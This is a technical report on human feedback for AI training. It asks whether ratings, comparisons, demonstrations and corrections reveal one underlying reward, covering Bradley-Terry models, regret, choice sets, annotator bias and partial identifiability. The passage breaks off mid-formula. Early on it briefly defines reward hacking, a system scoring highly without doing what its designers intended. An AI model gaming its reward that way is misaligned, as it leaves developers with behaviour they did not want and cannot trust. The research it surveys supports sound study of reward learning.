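# Do different kinds of human feedback measure the same underlying values?

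## The four kinds of feedback and how they train AI systems

Human feedback is information that people give an AI system about how they want it to behave. It comes mainly in four forms. A person can pick the better of two behaviours (a comparison), score one behaviour on a scale (a rating), do the task themselves (a demonstration) or fix something the system did (a correction). Developers train chatbots and robots on all four, and mostly treat them as evidence about one thing, what the person wants. That may be a mistake, because someone who gives high scores to one sort of answer might write a different sort.

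### Reward, policy and trajectory

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and the reward is a number that expresses how good a step or a whole trajectory was. RL adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible on average. For a robot, a trajectory might consist of the camera images and arm movements from one attempt to fold a shirt. For a chatbot, in the simplest treatment, it is a question and the reply.

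Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores the system's behaviour. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what number would suit a household robot or a car in city traffic. A badly chosen reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores highly without doing what its designers intended. Developers therefore usually learn the reward from people. They train a reward model, generally a neural network that assigns a number to a behaviour, on human feedback.

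Most methods assume that the person has a latent reward, an unobserved function that determines how good each behaviour is. The reward model computes a learned reward, which is an estimate of the latent one, and the policy trains on that estimate.

### One patient, two replies

Suppose a routine blood test shows that a patient has a slightly raised liver enzyme, and she writes to an AI assistant because she is afraid that her liver is failing. Reply A accurately explains that small rises are common, lists the usual causes, recommends a repeat test and names the symptoms that need urgent care, but its tone is impersonal. Reply B is warm throughout, but it falsely assures her that a result like hers never matters and needs no second test. An annotator (a person the developer pays for feedback) who judges these replies has to weigh accuracy against warmth, consciously or not.

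If she gives a rating, she looks at one reply and scores it, say 4 out of 5 for A and 2 for B. The reward model then predicts a score, and training shrinks the squared error:

loss = (v − r̂)²

Here v is the annotator's score and r̂ is the model's prediction. A prediction of 3 for reply A gives an error of 1, and a prediction of 3.9 gives an error of 0.01. Where one score covers many steps, as in simulated robotics, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) adds up the predicted rewards of all the steps and compares the total with the score. The squared error treats the gap between 2 and 3 as equal to the gap between 4 and 5, and one annotator's 4 as equal to another's.

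In a comparison she sees both replies and picks one. There is no score to predict, so developers need a model of how people choose, and the standard one dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r̂(A) − r̂(B))))

The rationality coefficient, β, expresses how reliably the annotator's choice follows the reward. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the reply with the higher reward. If β = 1 and A's reward is one unit higher than B's, the model assigns a probability of about 73% to her picking A. If A is three units higher, the probability is 95%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her actual choice. When A is one unit higher, the loss is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, so training changes the two rewards much more after a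 surprising choice than after an expected one.

Some developers also ask annotators how strong their preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two replies on five-point scales, then say whether one was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. One version of their loss multiplies the Bradley-Terry term by that strength, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". Other methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

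For ratings and comparisons, the annotator evaluates behaviour without producing any. For a demonstration, she has to write the reply herself, without replies A and B in front of her. The simplest way to learn from a demonstration is imitation, which raises the probability that the policy gives to what she did. For a language model, the loss at each token (a word or a piece of one) in her reply is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Imitation uses no reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which her behaviour would have been a good choice.

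Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties with that search. Demonstrations generally leave the reward underdetermined, and a system that learns from them has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator. People also often fail to demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Our annotator might write a short, dry reply because she finds it hard to comfort strangers in writing, and still like reply B's tone. Metz and colleagues avoid inverse RL by counting each demonstration as the winner of a comparison against random behaviour and applying the Bradley-Terry loss.

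A correction starts from something the system has already done. The annotator takes reply B, strikes out the false assurance, adds the advice to repeat the test and leaves the sympathy alone. Reward learning usually treats this edit as a comparison in which the corrected version beats the original, although she never explicitly compared them, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss again. This reuse is based on a theory that treats every kind of feedback as a choice guided by one reward. In robotics, a correction often means that an operator takes over the controls mid-task, and many developers simply train the policy to imitate what the operator did.

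### Where the feedback enters today

The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the common training sequence for language models: pretraining on raw text, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then training on human preferences. People no longer write all of the demonstrations. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes fine-tuning on more than 18 million samples, with other language models supplying much of the code and scientific reasoning. In the model card for its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) describes question-and-answer pairs that its staff construct or annotate "manually or automatically". People still make some of the comparisons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models.

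NVIDIA's recipe uses ratings and comparisons together. Its engineers trained an AI judge, a language model that reasons in writing about two replies before it scores them. For each pair, the judge had to reproduce a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5 for each reply and a comparison score from 1 (the first reply is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). It was penalized for its error on each of the three numbers. The judge's scores then provided the reward for training the chatbot, which came mainly from the two ratings, with the comparison score used only to break ties.

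If both replies are rated 3 and the comparison score is 2, the tie-break raises the first reply by 1.5 and lowers the second by 1.5, leaving them three points apart. Replies rated 4 and 3 stay one point apart, whatever the comparison score. This arithmetic makes sense only if ratings and comparisons measure the same quantity in convertible units, and even then the conversion looks rough.

Other developers rely even more on AI judges. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar judge that compares every pair of replies to a prompt. The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human annotations. They call one training stage "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but its reward comes from an existing open reward model. The question of what human feedback measures still matters with AI judges, because a judge that learns from human ratings can also learn any effects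 the rating scale had on the raters' answers.

A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, and training on these verifiable rewards requires no judgment of each reply. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) counts RL with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training entirely. Developers increasingly write rubrics for open-ended tasks that no program can check, such as comforting a frightened patient. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how an AI judge assesses a reply against explicit criteria one by one, and how a formula combines the results into a single reward.

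A rubric for the liver question might award two points for recommending a repeat test and one for acknowledging the patient's fear. This is in effect a rating split into parts, and its writer decides in advance how much warmth should count relative to accuracy, whereas in a comparison the annotator decides that when choosing between answers. The difference matters because, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision where answers can't be checked automatically.

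Robots depend more directly on demonstrations and corrections. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained a robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then let it practise tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. Each attempt received a success or failure label, which amounts to a two-point rating, and expert operators took over during some attempts to fix mistakes. A second network estimated whether each action had improved the robot's prospects, and the robot model learned from all the actions, each labelled good or bad according to that estimate. The team marked every correction as good, regardless of the estimate. They call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well, but they also report that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

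For the successor model, *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) kept flawed attempts in the training data and had people score the quality of each from 1 to 5. Unusually, they put the score in the text that accompanies the attempt during training instead of using it as a reward. When the robot is at work, its instructions always specify quality 5.

Developers disagree about what a correction is evidence of. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), the robot first imitates demonstrations, where it needs them, until it succeeds about 40% of the time. An operator's corrective actions then overwrite the robot's own during RL. *ROVE* (2026) relies less on the operator. Humanoid robots are hard to steer, so the recorded interventions include hesitant and even erroneous movements, and the method learns a separate estimate of which actions were worth taking. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections as a constraint. It predicts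 how a person would correct a movement and how consistently, then keeps the policy close to the human corrections in the dimensions where they agree and lets it deviate more where they vary.

### Why two pieces of feedback can disagree

Psychologists have long dealt with similar problems, and four of their terms apply here. A latent quantity, such as intelligence, is one that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from its effects. Reliability is the agreement between repeated measurements made with the same method. Validity is how well a method measures what its users intend it to measure. Method variance is systematic variation in scores that comes from how researchers ask people rather than from what those people value.

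Suppose ratings favour reply A and comparisons favour reply B. The cause may be random error. An annotator may misread a line, be tired, or find the two replies so close that she could favour either. If she answers many times, these errors tend to cancel out.

Different kinds of feedback may also conflict because they come from people who want different things. A nurse might put accuracy first, while someone who once waited alone for a test result might care more about kindness. If the nurse gave the ratings and the former patient made the comparisons, the results would conflict even though neither made a mistake, and more answers from both would only confirm the conflict. In pooled data, such differences are hard to tell apart from random error. Wang and colleagues sent each pair of replies to three to five annotators and found only moderate agreement on the raw preferences (a weighted kappa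 of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which could reflect carelessness, different priorities or both.

The remaining cause of disagreement is the method of asking, which is the one this report examines. For example, an attentive annotator who scores two replies separately may check the facts and rate A higher. When she sees them side by side, B's kindness may stand out, and she picks B. If she gives the same answers a month later, each method is reliable, but the two still disagree. Wang and colleagues suggest an effect of this general type, in which annotators have different expectations when they rate replies individually than when they rank them. Detecting the effect requires the same people to judge the same replies both ways, because collecting more feedback with either method alone would not reveal it.

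Simulations also cannot show whether a single reward lies behind the different kinds of feedback that people give. Metz and colleagues warn that kinds of feedback may carry "type-dependent biases", but they generated all of their feedback by computer from one known reward for each task. Their experiments can show how well each kind trains a system when all of them come from the same reward.

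## The claim that one reward guides every kind of feedback

Simulated feedback reflects a single reward because a programmer designed it to. The usual argument that human feedback also reflects a single reward rests on a formalism from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). The paper models each kind of feedback as a choice among options, in which a person is more likely to pick options that lead to better behaviour.

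### Feedback as a choice

The formalism needs two things besides the reward. One is the choice set, which contains the options the person could have picked. The other is a grounding function, ψ, which turns each option into a behaviour. It is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, and a spoken instruction or a push on a robot's arm is not yet a behaviour of the robot. The probability that the person picks option c is then

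P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the latent reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that people settle for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the choice rules that fit this description, the exponential one is the most random, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

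A person who hits a robot's off switch could instead have done nothing. Switching the robot off corresponds to whatever it had done so far, followed by standing still. Doing nothing corresponds to the robot completing its motion. The robot can infer that she probably prefers the first behavior, though she never described either.

For a comparison, the choice set is the pair on the screen and each option grounds to itself, so the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

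For a demonstration d, the choice set is every behaviour d′ that the person could have produced:

P(d) = exp(β · r(d)) / Σ exp(β · r(d′))

For a correction e, it is every change e′ that she could have made:

P(e) = exp(β · r(ψ(e))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(e′)))

When an operator pushes a robot's arm, ψ maps the push to the planned path, bent smoothly through the new position with both ends fixed. When an annotator edits text, ψ(e) is the edited reply. A common shortcut is to count a correction as a preference for the corrected behaviour over the original, which reduces this choice set to those two options.

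A system can run these formulas backwards, from the choice to the reward. Return to the patient with the raised liver enzyme, and add a reply C, a dense clinical summary that is more complete than A and has no word of comfort. Suppose the annotator has one of two latent rewards:

| Reply | Reward if she values accuracy | Reward if she values warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A (accurate, impersonal) | 2 | 1 |
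| B (warm, partly false) | 1 | 2 |
| C (complete, cold) | 3 | 0 |

The system starts with even odds that she values accuracy or warmth, and with β = 1. In a comparison, she would pick A over B with probability 0.73 if she values accuracy and 0.27 if she values warmth. If she picks A, the system applies Bayes' rule by dividing 0.73 by the sum of the two, so the probability it assigns to her valuing accuracy rises from 0.5 to about 0.73.

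Now suppose she writes C herself, when she could have written any of the three. The probability of C is e³ / (e² + e¹ + e³), or 0.67, if she values accuracy, and e⁰ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰), or 0.09, if she values warmth. From this feedback alone, the system's belief that she values accuracy rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. When it uses both pieces of feedback, the system multiplies their probabilities and reaches 0.95.

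The formalism uses that multiplication to combine any number of kinds of feedback, each with its own β. The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, and method variance violates this condition. If a side-by-side layout makes warmth stand out, it pushes all of her comparisons in the same direction. After a thousand comparisons, the system will assign very high probability to a preference that comes partly from the layout.

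The formalism is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and off switches. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) treats comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops as observations of one latent reward, and it too assumes independence.

### Why ratings need an extra model

Graded ratings fit the scheme badly. When an annotator gives reply A a 4 out of 5, the 4 doesn't correspond to any behaviour that the reward function could score. Jeon and colleagues cover only a two-valued version, in which a person rewards (+1) or punishes (−1) what a robot did. They treat +1 as a choice of the robot's behaviour and −1 as a choice of the behaviour the person expected, citing evidence that people reward and punish relative to expectations. The same behaviour can therefore get +1 from someone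 who expected little and −1 from someone who expected a lot.

For a longer scale, Baur and colleagues add a separate model of how people turn quality into numbers. It places cutpoints, ψ₁ to ψ₄ for a five-point scale, along the range of possible rewards (these ψs are thresholds and have nothing to do with grounding). The annotator's impression of a reply is its reward plus some noise, and she gives a 4 if that impression falls between the third and fourth cutpoints:

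P(rating = k) = F(ψₖ − r) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r)

F is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Unlike the squared error, this model allows uneven gaps between scores.

The same rating can be evidence for different values, depending on the annotator's cutpoints. Suppose an annotator gives reply A a 4, and her cutpoints are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The probability of a 4 is 0.23 if she values accuracy and 0.15 if she values warmth, so belief that she values accuracy rises to 0.61. A more generous annotator might have cutpoints at −2, −1, 0 and 1. She gives 5s more readily, so a 4 from her is weaker praise. The two probabilities are then reversed, and belief that she values accuracy falls to 0.39. The system has to learn the cutpoints as well as the reward, because the reward doesn't determine them.

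### The argument in four premises

The case for pooling different kinds of feedback comes down to this:

1. The person has a stable latent reward.
2. Every kind of feedback is a choice that this reward guides.
3. The system knows the choice set and the grounding.
4. Feedback departs from the reward only through random noise, whose strength β describes.

If all four premises hold, every kind of feedback measures the same thing, though some kinds can reveal more about it than others. Psychologists dispute whether people have a stable preference before anyone asks for it. Even if people do have one, the other premises have problems.

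### Summed reward or regret

Reward can guide a choice in more than one way. When a person compares two clips of a robot, most methods assume that she favours the clip whose steps have the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions.

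One thought experiment compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip, so a person who judged the clips by their total reward would prefer the car that is about to crash.

Where luck plays no part, the regret of a clip is

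regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

and V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. Suppose every step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away, so V(start) = −5. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 and leave three to go, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from it also cost 2 but leave seven to go, for a regret of 4. The sums are equal at −2, although hardly anyone would call the clips equally good.

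To see which account fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid and each event has a dollar value. Fifty people passed the comprehension checks and gave 1,812 comparisons. The researchers scored each account by its logarithmic loss, as used in Bradley-Terry training, averaged over the comparisons, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores mean that the typical probability given to a person's choice was about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but neither account predicts individual choices well.

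*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes another candidate, which adds the reward the person expects to come next to the summed reward. This separates her goals from her beliefs. *SP3O* (2026) takes a position between summed reward and regret, so which candidate is right remains open.

Defenders of a single reward can accommodate much of this, because all of these accounts keep the latent reward and change only the rule that connects it to the choice. Summed reward and regret predict the same choice between complete chatbot replies to the same prompt, since both replies start from the same place and nothing remains to be done after either. They can predict different choices when the behaviour is unfinished. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to partial chains of reasoning, where a reader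 may reverse her preference if she expects a bad continuation.

Using the wrong rule may also do little harm to the policy. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what a system learns if it assumes people judge by sums of reward when they actually judge by regret. It learns the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. Maximizing this leads to the same actions as maximizing the true reward, though errors in the estimate can spoil the result if the best action's estimated advantage isn't exactly zero.

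This defence doesn't justify pooling comparisons and ratings. The clip of the walk towards the goal and the clip of the walk away from it have the same summed reward, but their optimal advantages are 0 and −4. If comparisons followed regret and ratings followed summed reward, a developer who fitted one function to both would be averaging two different quantities, even though a single latent reward produced all the feedback.

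### What else the person could have done

The choice set for a comparison is usually obvious, because the system displayed the options. For demonstrations and corrections, the system has to guess the choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may guess wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

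The same can happen with the annotator who wrote reply C. If she finds it hard to comfort strangers in writing, B may never have been an option. With only A and C to choose from, the system's belief in accuracy should have risen to 0.73, but it rose to 0.88 because the system assumed she had three options. If C was the only kind of reply she could write, her demonstration was no evidence about her values, and the belief should have stayed at 0.5.

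Some of these errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that a wrong choice set does no harm on average if the system is as likely to assume too few options as too many, and if the person would have picked the same option from either set. In their simulations, the typical error was too small to change what the robot did, although the worst errors led it to infer the opposite of the truth. But the proof offers little reassurance about written demonstrations, because people who can't write warmly lack the same options every time, which pushes the system's errors in the same direction.

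### Whether mistakes are random

Behavioural economists have documented many systematic errors, such as short-sightedness and over-optimism. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality and had a learner infer their rewards. When the learner treated a systematic bias as random noise, it could infer the rewards so poorly that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess.

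They also found that biases can help a learner that models them correctly. In their driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she cares about speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so her bias reveals her preference. All but one of the simulated departures from rationality could, at some strength, reveal more than perfect rationality did. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength could still beat one that assumed random noise.

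Other work supports cautious optimism. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers a model that allows for consistent mistakes and predicted human behaviour better than the random-noise model.

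Choosing a better value of β doesn't remove the need for such a model. Developers can fit β separately to each kind of feedback, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does with simulated biases, and so give less weight to an unreliable kind. But as long as β is positive, the formula makes the option with the higher reward the more likely choice, so it can't represent a layout or a question that reliably leads a person to choose the option with the lower reward.

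The remaining difficulty is finding out which biases people have. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because researchers can't observe anyone's latent reward. Researchers could ask people to describe it, but those descriptions would be more feedback, with its own biases.

### Changing the answers while the reward stays fixed

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by assigning participants a reward function. They again used the delivery game, in which each move subtracts 1 point, or 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps, then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long.

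The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one way of comparing, such as by summed reward or by regret. Every group in an experiment had the same reward, so any systematic difference between the groups' comparisons had to come from how the researchers had prepared or questioned each group.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's summed reward, 43 saw information about its regret, and 42 controls saw only the paths. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers. In the second, ten people per group learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". They practised with feedback and then answered a question about that quantity. A third experiment repeated the training but collected the comparisons in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values.

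The fourth changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to elicit summed reward, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to elicit regret.

The last experiment also varied the wording, with ten people per group, but added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so a good decision did not always lead to a good result. One question again targeted regret. Another, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", targeted the change in expected return, which counts the rewards on the path and those expected from where it ends, and so includes the effects of good or bad luck.

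The table gives the share of comparisons that each rule predicts correctly if people apply it without error:

| What the researchers changed | Rule they steered people towards | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on display | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
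| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Wording, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Wording, with random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people numbers and training them in the same game both had large, statistically significant effects, whether the aim was summed reward or regret. Training towards summed reward carried over to the new game, but training towards regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since participants found regret harder to work out, and the controls were already close to regret.

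Wording alone had a significant effect only for summed reward. With the tunnels, neither question significantly moved people towards its target. The researchers had designed the "start with" question for something else, but it significantly shifted people's comparisons towards regret on a measure based on the probability of each choice. Wording can evidently have effects that its designers can't predict.

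After training towards summed reward, people's comparisons fitted summed reward better than the controls' did, but fitted regret worse. If the steered groups had simply understood the game better, their comparisons should have fitted every rule better. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. The opposite shifts in fit are hard to explain unless people used the same reward in different ways.

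The changes also affected what a system learned. When the interface displayed the quantity that the algorithm assumed, the learned reward led to near-optimal driving more often. Training people to compare paths by summed reward made near-optimal driving less frequent in the original game, even though the comparisons now matched the algorithm's assumption. The likely reason is that these comparisons still didn't contain enough information to determine the reward. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the comparison of two equally long paths, but it can change whether the van should finish its trip or drive around forever. The data contained few pairs of unequal length, and results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial ones.

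Some of these results are firmer than others. The training experiment partly measured obedience, because the researchers told people which rule to use. Those taught to go by the score so far rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, against 6.3 for those taught regret. The researchers also excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group. The display and wording experiments are closer to what might happen by accident in ordinary annotation. The display experiment has many more participants than the wording experiment, which had nine per group after the researchers excluded 33 of 60. The wording experiment's significance tests also count individual comparisons rather than people, so a few unusual people could account for much of the effect.

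Even with those reservations, the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that feedback reflects the reward plus random noise. The participants all gave the same kind of feedback, in games with explicit point values, yet the way researchers presented the task changed which path they favoured. Ratings, demonstrations and corrections differ from comparisons by much more than a line of text or a number on a screen. Annotators weighing accuracy against warmth also have no point values to consult, and nobody can check their answers against a known reward.

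## What each kind of feedback can reveal when nobody makes mistakes

Even if an annotator never makes a mistake and answers unlimited questions, her feedback could fit more than one latent reward. If she picks reply A over reply B, her rewards might be 2 and 1, or 200 and 100, and asking her again wouldn't settle which. A reward is partially identifiable when even unlimited data narrows it down only to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out that set for several kinds of feedback.

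The set differs between kinds of feedback. A developer who learns one reward from ratings and another from demonstrations may therefore get two reward functions that look different, even though the same underlying reward produced all the feedback.

### Two rewards that look different and recommend the same thing

Some changes to a reward make no difference to the best policy. Doubling every reward is one. Adding a constant to every step is another, provided that all trajectories last equally long or go on forever. (In the delivery game, where the van could end its trip early, a constant did matter.)

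Potential shaping is less obvious. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Along a trajectory, the formula adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it again on departure, so these terms cancel. In an endless trajectory, all that remains is −Φ(start), and nothing the system does can change where it started.

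Take a household robot that moves between a hall and a kitchen, and whose owner wants it in the kitchen. Each minute it either stays where it is or changes rooms. The plain reward is 1 for every minute that ends in the kitchen. The shaped reward uses γ = 0.5, a potential of 0 for the hall and a potential of −4 for the kitchen:

| Move | Plain reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
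| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under both rewards, the robot does best by being in the kitchen, whichever room it starts in, even though the correlation between the two columns is −0.24. The shaped reward penalizes entering the kitchen and is highest for leaving it, but a robot that stays in the kitchen collects 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, while one that leaves for good collects 4. From the hall, going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 2, while remaining in the hall is worth 0.

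A simpler version of the problem arises with chatbots. Suppose one reward model scores the two replies to each of two prompts 3 and 1. A second model scores the first pair 3 and 1 but the second pair 13 and 11. Both models rank the replies to each prompt in the same order and by the same margin, but their scores correlate at only about 0.2, so raw correlation is a poor test of whether two kinds of feedback agree.

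### What each kind leaves open

The table gives the main results, assuming unlimited feedback in one fixed environment. In every row, the rewards of situations that can never arise also remain undetermined.

| Feedback | Assumption about the person | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Reports the exact total reward of a complete trajectory | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state |
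| Comparison without error | Always picks the complete trajectory with the higher total | Rescaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and sometimes more |
| Comparison with random error | Follows Bradley-Terry with a known β | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Demonstration without error | Shows all the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
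| Demonstration with random error | Follows the exponential choice rule with a known β | Any shaping, and transfers of reward between an action's chance outcomes |
| Correction without error | Always improves on a trajectory from the same starting state | At least rescaling and any shaping |

The result for ratings generously assumes that they are exact. Even exact ratings can't separate the two rewards if the robot always starts in the hall, where the potential is 0, because every complete run then earns the same total under both. If it sometimes starts in the kitchen, the totals for those runs differ by 4, so one exact rating of such a run is enough to separate the rewards. Real ratings are much coarser. On a five-point scale with unknown cutpoints, an error-free annotator reveals only which replies fall in the same band and how the bands are ordered.

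Random error can make comparisons more informative. If an annotator always picks the better reply, a developer can learn the order of the replies but not the size of the gaps between them. If she follows Bradley-Terry and judges the same pair many times, the developer can infer the size of the gap from how often she picks the better reply. Skalse and colleagues stress that this works only if her errors have exactly the assumed form. The developer also has to know β from some other source, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

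How much better one reply is than another matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the best possible reply is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. A system can give a safe, middling reply or attempt an ambitious one that turns out best half the time and worst the other half. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so it is better than a middling reply worth 4 but worse than one worth 6. Error-free comparisons of finished replies would be the same in both cases. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied contain enough information to find the best policy in the environment the data came from, but error-free comparisons are the notable exception.

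Flawless demonstrations are enough for that purpose, but they reveal little else. The annotator who writes reply C shows that C is best, and she might still rank A above B or B above A. In mathematical terms, a new reward R′ is compatible with the demonstrations if there is some function Ψ for which

average of R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when the action a was already among the best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe the danger. If a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system has learned the order A, C, B, it behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable. Then it heads for the state the user likes least.

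A demonstrator who makes random errors of the exponential kind reveals more, because the frequency of each inferior action shows how inferior it is. But her choices don't reveal how reward divides among the chance outcomes of an action. If a door sticks half the time, giving the robot a reward of 2 for getting through and nothing for failing has the same average as giving it 1 for every attempt. In another house, where the door sticks nine times out of ten, the averages are 0.2 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the odds in the new environment differ from the old ones, a learned reward with this ambiguity can be wrong by any amount.

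Their theorems don't cover corrections, but *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* does, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In its model, the original and corrected trajectories start in the same state, so shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount and corrections can't reveal it. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons leave strictly fewer possible rewards than unlimited corrections or demonstrations do. But in its gridworld example with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations rule out the most rewards, since each one implies that the demonstrated path beats every alternative.

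In that proof, comparisons reveal more than corrections because they can include trajectories with different starting states. Chatbot annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt. Under that restriction, unlimited comparisons and unlimited corrections would impose the same constraints.

Using several kinds of feedback can narrow the set of possible rewards further. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint and keep only the rewards that satisfy all of them. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the remaining rewards. If that loss is small, the ambiguity is harmless for the task. But Skalse and colleagues found that most data sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward as long as the environment stays the same, so a new environment may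 help more than a new kind of feedback. In the machine-teaching experiments, a method that first chose informative environments and then chose feedback within them learned rewards that caused no loss in unseen gridworlds, whichever kind of feedback it used.

This way of combining feedback assumes that both kinds follow the same reward. If ratings and demonstrations followed different rewards, the two sets of candidates might not overlap, which would be evidence that either this assumption or the assumed model of the person was wrong. In practice, developers multiply probabilities that are never exactly zero, so the calculation returns a compromise without flagging the conflict.

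### Measuring distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores constants, scale and shaping, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first stage converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

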